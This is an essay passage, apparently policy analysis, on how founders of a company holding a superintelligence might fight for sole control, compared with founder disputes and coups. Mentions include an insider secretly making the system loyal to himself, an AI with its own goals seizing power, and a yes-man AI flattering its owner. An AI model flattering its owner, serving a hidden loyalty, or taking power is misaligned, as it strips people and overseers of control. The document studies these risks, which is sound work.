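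Nadia's behaviour might give little warning that the court was becoming less able to stop her. Suppose she would gain G from sole control and would lose L if she tried for it and the court stopped her. If the court's chance of stopping her is p, she would expect to gain by trying when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, or when p is less than G/(G + L). If the penalty is four times the prize, she obeys as long as the court has more than a 20 per cent chance of stopping her. That chance could fall from 90 per cent to 25 without changing what she does, and Lena and Marc might take her continued obedience as proof that the law still protected them. Superintelligence could also make the prize much larger. If the prize equalled the penalty, Nadia would defy any court with less than an even chance of stopping her.

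The founders could avoid this by building the voting rule into the system, so that it acts on an important instruction only when two of the three approve. Nadia could then no longer act alone. 80,000 Hours similarly recommends that military AI should need several independent authorisations before taking extreme actions. But the founders would also have to decide how many approvals it takes to change the rule. If it takes two, Lena and Marc can remove Nadia, and she can't appeal to anyone. If it takes three, nobody can remove anybody, but each founder can block every later change, and if one of them died, the rule might become impossible to change.

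An insider might also secretly make the system loyal to himself, and his colleagues would keep voting without knowing that their votes no longer counted.

By shutting out her rivals, Lena and Marc, Nadia also loses two people who might have noticed that something was wrong. A reader of Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups pointed out that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and can't easily use other people to keep it under control. If the system had goals of its own, it would then be well placed to take power for itself.

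AI could also make coups more like this dispute. An officer who plans a coup today must persuade other soldiers to follow him, and they may mutiny if he gives an unlawful order. 80,000 Hours warns that AI-controlled weapons might carry out even unlawful orders. Whoever could command the weapons would then not need to persuade anyone. Access to AI systems would decide both kinds of contest, and a leader who gained access to a military system would also be able to use force. The assumption that a company's leaders won't use force therefore depends on what their system can do.

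### Where control goes after a dispute

The record of founder disputes only weakly supports the idea that they leave fewer people in control. Jobs lost to a hired manager and Kalanick to investors. The studies of founder replacement don't record whether one founder ended up with voting control. Zuckerberg and Musk each control a company, but largely because they hold shares with extra votes.

Outsiders gained from these disputes because founders needed their money or management skills. A group with a superintelligence might need neither. As an invented example, suppose ten founding teams have serious disputes. Outsiders take control after six, one founder takes control after two, and the other two change nothing. Without outsiders, the first six disputes might never have started, leaving two takeovers by a founder. Or the founders might have fought anyway. If those six disputes had then ended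 like the other four, half of them would have left one founder in control, for a total of five. We can't tell from the outsiders' victories which is more likely, because investors both cause disputes between founders and take control when they end.

A group can also grow. OpenAI's board began with four members and later had seven, according to Mother Jones. A member who feared losing a vote might propose an ally, though the majority would have little reason to accept someone who would weaken it. In 2017, when Musk needed his co-founders' agreement, he offered to let OpenAI's board expand to as many as 16 members. A group that no longer needed anyone's agreement would have less reason to make such offers.

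### What could still stop or reverse an ouster

An ouster at a company can be reversed today. Fan and Nguyen record that Altman lost his job, got it back and later rejoined the board. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in their Forethought report that AI could end powerful people's reliance on others, which is the main reason to think this could change. They are mostly concerned with society as a whole, but the same reasoning applies to a member whose colleagues want him gone. Courts, staff, investors and rivals now give him some protection.

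Courts can cancel an unlawful transaction, as one did when craigslist's controllers diluted eBay's stake. Replacing a company's staff with AI would not by itself weaken the courts, because a judge can order a bank to freeze an account or the police to enter a data centre without the staff's cooperation. But the bank and the police have to obey, so courts would lose their power over someone who controlled the state or could resist it.

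Staff would lose most of their leverage much earlier. In 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. If AI had allowed OpenAI to run with a twentieth of its staff, the company would have needed about 39 people to stay, and up to 70 had not signed. The threat would have been much weaker, provided the people who stayed had the right skills.

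The staff restored Altman as chief executive after the board had exercised its legal right to dismiss him. Employees who can leave together protect the leader they prefer, who may well be the one most able to dominate his colleagues. If AI had already replaced the staff, the board's decision would probably have stood, as long as the directors rather than Altman could instruct the system. Automation would therefore strengthen whichever side had access to the system, which would not always be the chief executive's.

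Investors have the most influence while a company needs their next payment. Musk's refusal to keep funding OpenAI hurt it because it had no income to replace his donations. A superintelligence that could earn its own money would remove this restraint, though investors would keep their legal rights for as long as courts could enforce them. Investors may not want to use those rights to protect a founder, because they care about returns and have shown little sign of paying less for companies that one founder controls.

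Rivals can hire the loser or help him start again. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg Want to Control AI* describes how Musk built a competitor to ChatGPT at xAI while fighting OpenAI in court. He also looked for an ally in Zuckerberg, asking him in early 2025 whether he was interested in "bidding on the Open AI IP" (intellectual property), according to court filings that Mother Jones cites. Musk did not regain any control over OpenAI through these efforts, but xAI gave him an AI system of his own.

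This option depends on the company's lead being small. Herd doubts that several people could control almost equally powerful systems for long, because the leaders would probably sabotage other projects on the advice of their own AI. He finds only the United States and China plausible as near-equals. An expelled founder might still have access to a weaker system. In his debate with Herd, cousin_it expected people with weaker AI to manage some small-scale resistance to power and some self-reliance. Herd thinks that resistance to someone with a superintelligence would fail, and would affect only how much force the ruler had to use. Neither describes a way for an expelled founder to return to power.

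| Restraint | If AI replaced the staff | If the winner also had power over the state |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Still effective, though slow | Ineffective |
| Staff who can leave | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Investors | Weaker once the system earns enough money | Unable to enforce their rights |
| Rivals who hire the loser | Weaker, because his skills are worth less | At the winner's mercy, except perhaps abroad |

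The AI system could be another restraint if its developers made it refuse to help one member shut out the others. 80,000 Hours suggests measures that would help, such as publishing how a company intends its models to behave and restricting who inside the company can use versions that follow any instruction. These would work best if the company adopted them before a dispute, since afterwards the winner would decide what the system refused.

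According to cousin_it, rulers won't accept a system that second-guesses them. He cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI place no restrictions on it as evidence. A group whose members haven't yet fought for control may accept such a system, because each member would want it to refuse the others. Suppose six people share power equally and each has the same chance of winning all of it in a fight. Each gets a sixth of the power on average either way, so anyone who dislikes risk should prefer a system that prevents the fight. A member who is sure he would win has no such reason, and he may be the chief executive whose consent the others need.

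### Company and coup compared

| | Dispute in a company | Coup | Group with a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Votes, dismissals, new shares | Open and illegal seizure of power, often by soldiers | Access to the system, and votes while the members honour them |
| Outside enforcer | Courts and police | Rarely any, though foreign governments may step in | Courts at first, perhaps nobody later |
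| What the loser keeps | Usually shares, money and the freedom to start again | Whatever the winners allow | The same as in a company while courts can protect him |
| Dependence on supporters | Staff, directors and investors | Soldiers and officials | Possibly none |
| Reversibility | A lawsuit, a new vote or a negotiated return | A counter-coup | Possibly none once law fails |

The company is the closer precedent for how people would try to take control of superintelligence, at least at the start. People who run an AI company already have votes, offices and passwords, and would use them before anything else. They would also know one another as colleagues. The coup becomes the closer precedent when no court can make the winner obey, because nobody outside the group could then guarantee whatever the loser was allowed to keep.

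How people fight for control probably depends on what they would keep if they lost. Saverin lost his influence at Facebook but ended up with shares worth billions, and Jobs left Apple with a large block of its stock and no reason to fear for his life. People can settle on such terms. Herd notes that most monarchs who lost power risked death or torture for themselves and their families. A member of the group who expected to be at the mercy of his former colleagues would have reason to strike first, even if he had no wish to rule alone. A contest over superintelligence may therefore be less restrained than founder disputes suggest.

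Company ousters and coups both require a plotter to recruit supporters. Williams needed directors to remove Dorsey, and a colonel needs other officers. Any of these people may refuse or reveal the plan, and one of Apple's executives evidently did reveal Jobs's plan to oust Sculley. A person who could instruct a superintelligence on their own would not have to recruit anyone. Both precedents could therefore lead people to overestimate how hard it would be to shut out a colleague.

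### Would a secure ruler want to remove anyone?

Herd thinks people behave better once their power is secure, which is a reason to doubt that these contests would be as cruel as coups. No ruler has ever had secure power, so he thinks the record of tyrants is weak evidence of how someone protected by a loyal superintelligence would behave. He also blames much of the suffering under dictators on ignorance and bad incentives. A Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that output collapsed in later years. An honest and highly competent AI adviser would have exposed the plan at once. Herd puts the chance of a good or very good long-term outcome under a single ruler at 90 to 99 per cent, though he stresses how uncertain such guesses are.

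If Herd is right, a ruler with nothing to fear has no defensive reason to purge. But when members of a group can expel one another, none of them is secure, and the quickest way to become secure may be to expel the rest. Herd himself expects a rough transition if people have to compete, and he favours a small cooperative group only if its members couldn't gain from a power struggle. His argument is better evidence that a winner would treat former colleagues decently than that the winner would leave them in power.

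According to cousin_it, the loser shouldn't count on decent treatment either. He argues that abuse grows with the difference in power, and that a single ruler can treat different subjects very differently, as Leopold II of Belgium did in being good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese. Herd replies that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with a superintelligence would be too rich to need anything from his subjects. When cousin_it objects that the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour and still treated them terribly, Herd answers that it wanted their land.

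An expelled co-founder would be in a similar position, since the winner would need neither his work nor his consent. His shares would be worth almost nothing to someone who could create far greater wealth, so the winner would lose little by either letting him keep them or taking them away. We can't tell from the historical examples which the winner would choose, because they all involve rulers who still wanted something scarce.

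Security may not remove every motive for a purge. People who are safe and rich still worry about what others think of them. Herd accepts this but expects the worry to do more good than harm, because the simplest way to win admiration is to give people what they want. This argument seems less convincing for co-founders than for subjects. According to Bilton, Twitter's founders fought over power and influence, not money. A grateful public might admire a ruler, but he might still want to remove a former equal who remembers how he won, even if that person posed no threat.

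He would then be left with the dependent companions whom *The value of moral diversity* warns about. The essay roughly estimates that most of the benefit of being challenged by equals comes from moving from one ruler to between ten and a hundred. Other benefits, such as the chance of including someone with exceptionally good values, keep growing until 10,000 to a million people share power. These estimates assume that the rulers differ as much as people picked at random from around the world. Five founders of one company would be much more alike, so they would lose less by shrinking to one than these estimates imply, mostly because they had less diversity to begin with.

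Herd and cousin_it also disagree about whether the AI would flatter its owner. cousin_it argues that rulers have always wanted yes-men and will now want a yes-man AI, which would let them lose touch with reality. Herd thinks a superintelligence would flatter someone only if he asked it to, and that he would remember asking. This is a weak safeguard, since people ignore things they remember. Herd concedes that leaders tend to collect sycophants and avoid people who raise painful questions. A colleague with an equal vote is harder to avoid, so a leader may be tempted to remove him.

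### The company first, the coup afterwards

The two precedents may apply one after the other. Before the system is ready, the company needs staff and money, and founder disputes are the best guide. Once AI can do the work, staff and investors lose their influence, but the members can still sue one another. Their disputes would then look like the one between eBay and craigslist, in which the outcome depended on the company's documents and what a judge thought fair. If one of the members later gains power over the state, no judge can help the others, and the closest precedent is a purge within a junta.

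A company's founders could escape the law through a coup against the government rather than against a colleague. 80,000 Hours describes how developers might use a system they had built internally to gather enough wealth and resources to overpower other centres of power. If Lena, Marc and Nadia did this together, they would destroy the only body that could enforce their shareholder agreement. Any of them who expected to be outvoted or shut out afterwards should therefore refuse to take part. A member may thus have a selfish reason to defend the state's power over the company, even if he would share in the gains from a coup.

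Members who see the change coming will act before it happens. If Marc thinks courts will be powerless in a year, he has a year to secure his own access or remove Nadia's while a judge would still uphold the vote. The company's rules determine who is best placed during that year. They may also determine who has no chance at all, because a founder who had lost a lawful vote and left with a fortune would be outside the group when the courts lost their power.

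Courts may be too slow to help in the meantime. The craigslist ruling came more than two years after eBay sued. If the company's leader gained power over the state only a year after the company automated its staff, a lawsuit that long would end too late, even if the founder filed it on the first day. Judges can issue temporary orders faster, and Benchmark asked for one to stop Kalanick from filling two board seats. Compliance with a temporary order against using a superintelligence would be much harder to check, because the judge would need someone who could tell what the system was doing.

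At some companies the sequence might start with one person already in control. If Meta or SpaceX built the first superintelligence, Zuckerberg or Musk would begin with the right to choose the board and would have no equals to remove by a junta's methods. Employees who held the passwords could refuse to hand over access, as Allen Wu refused to hand over the seal at Arm China, but the law would be on the controller's side.
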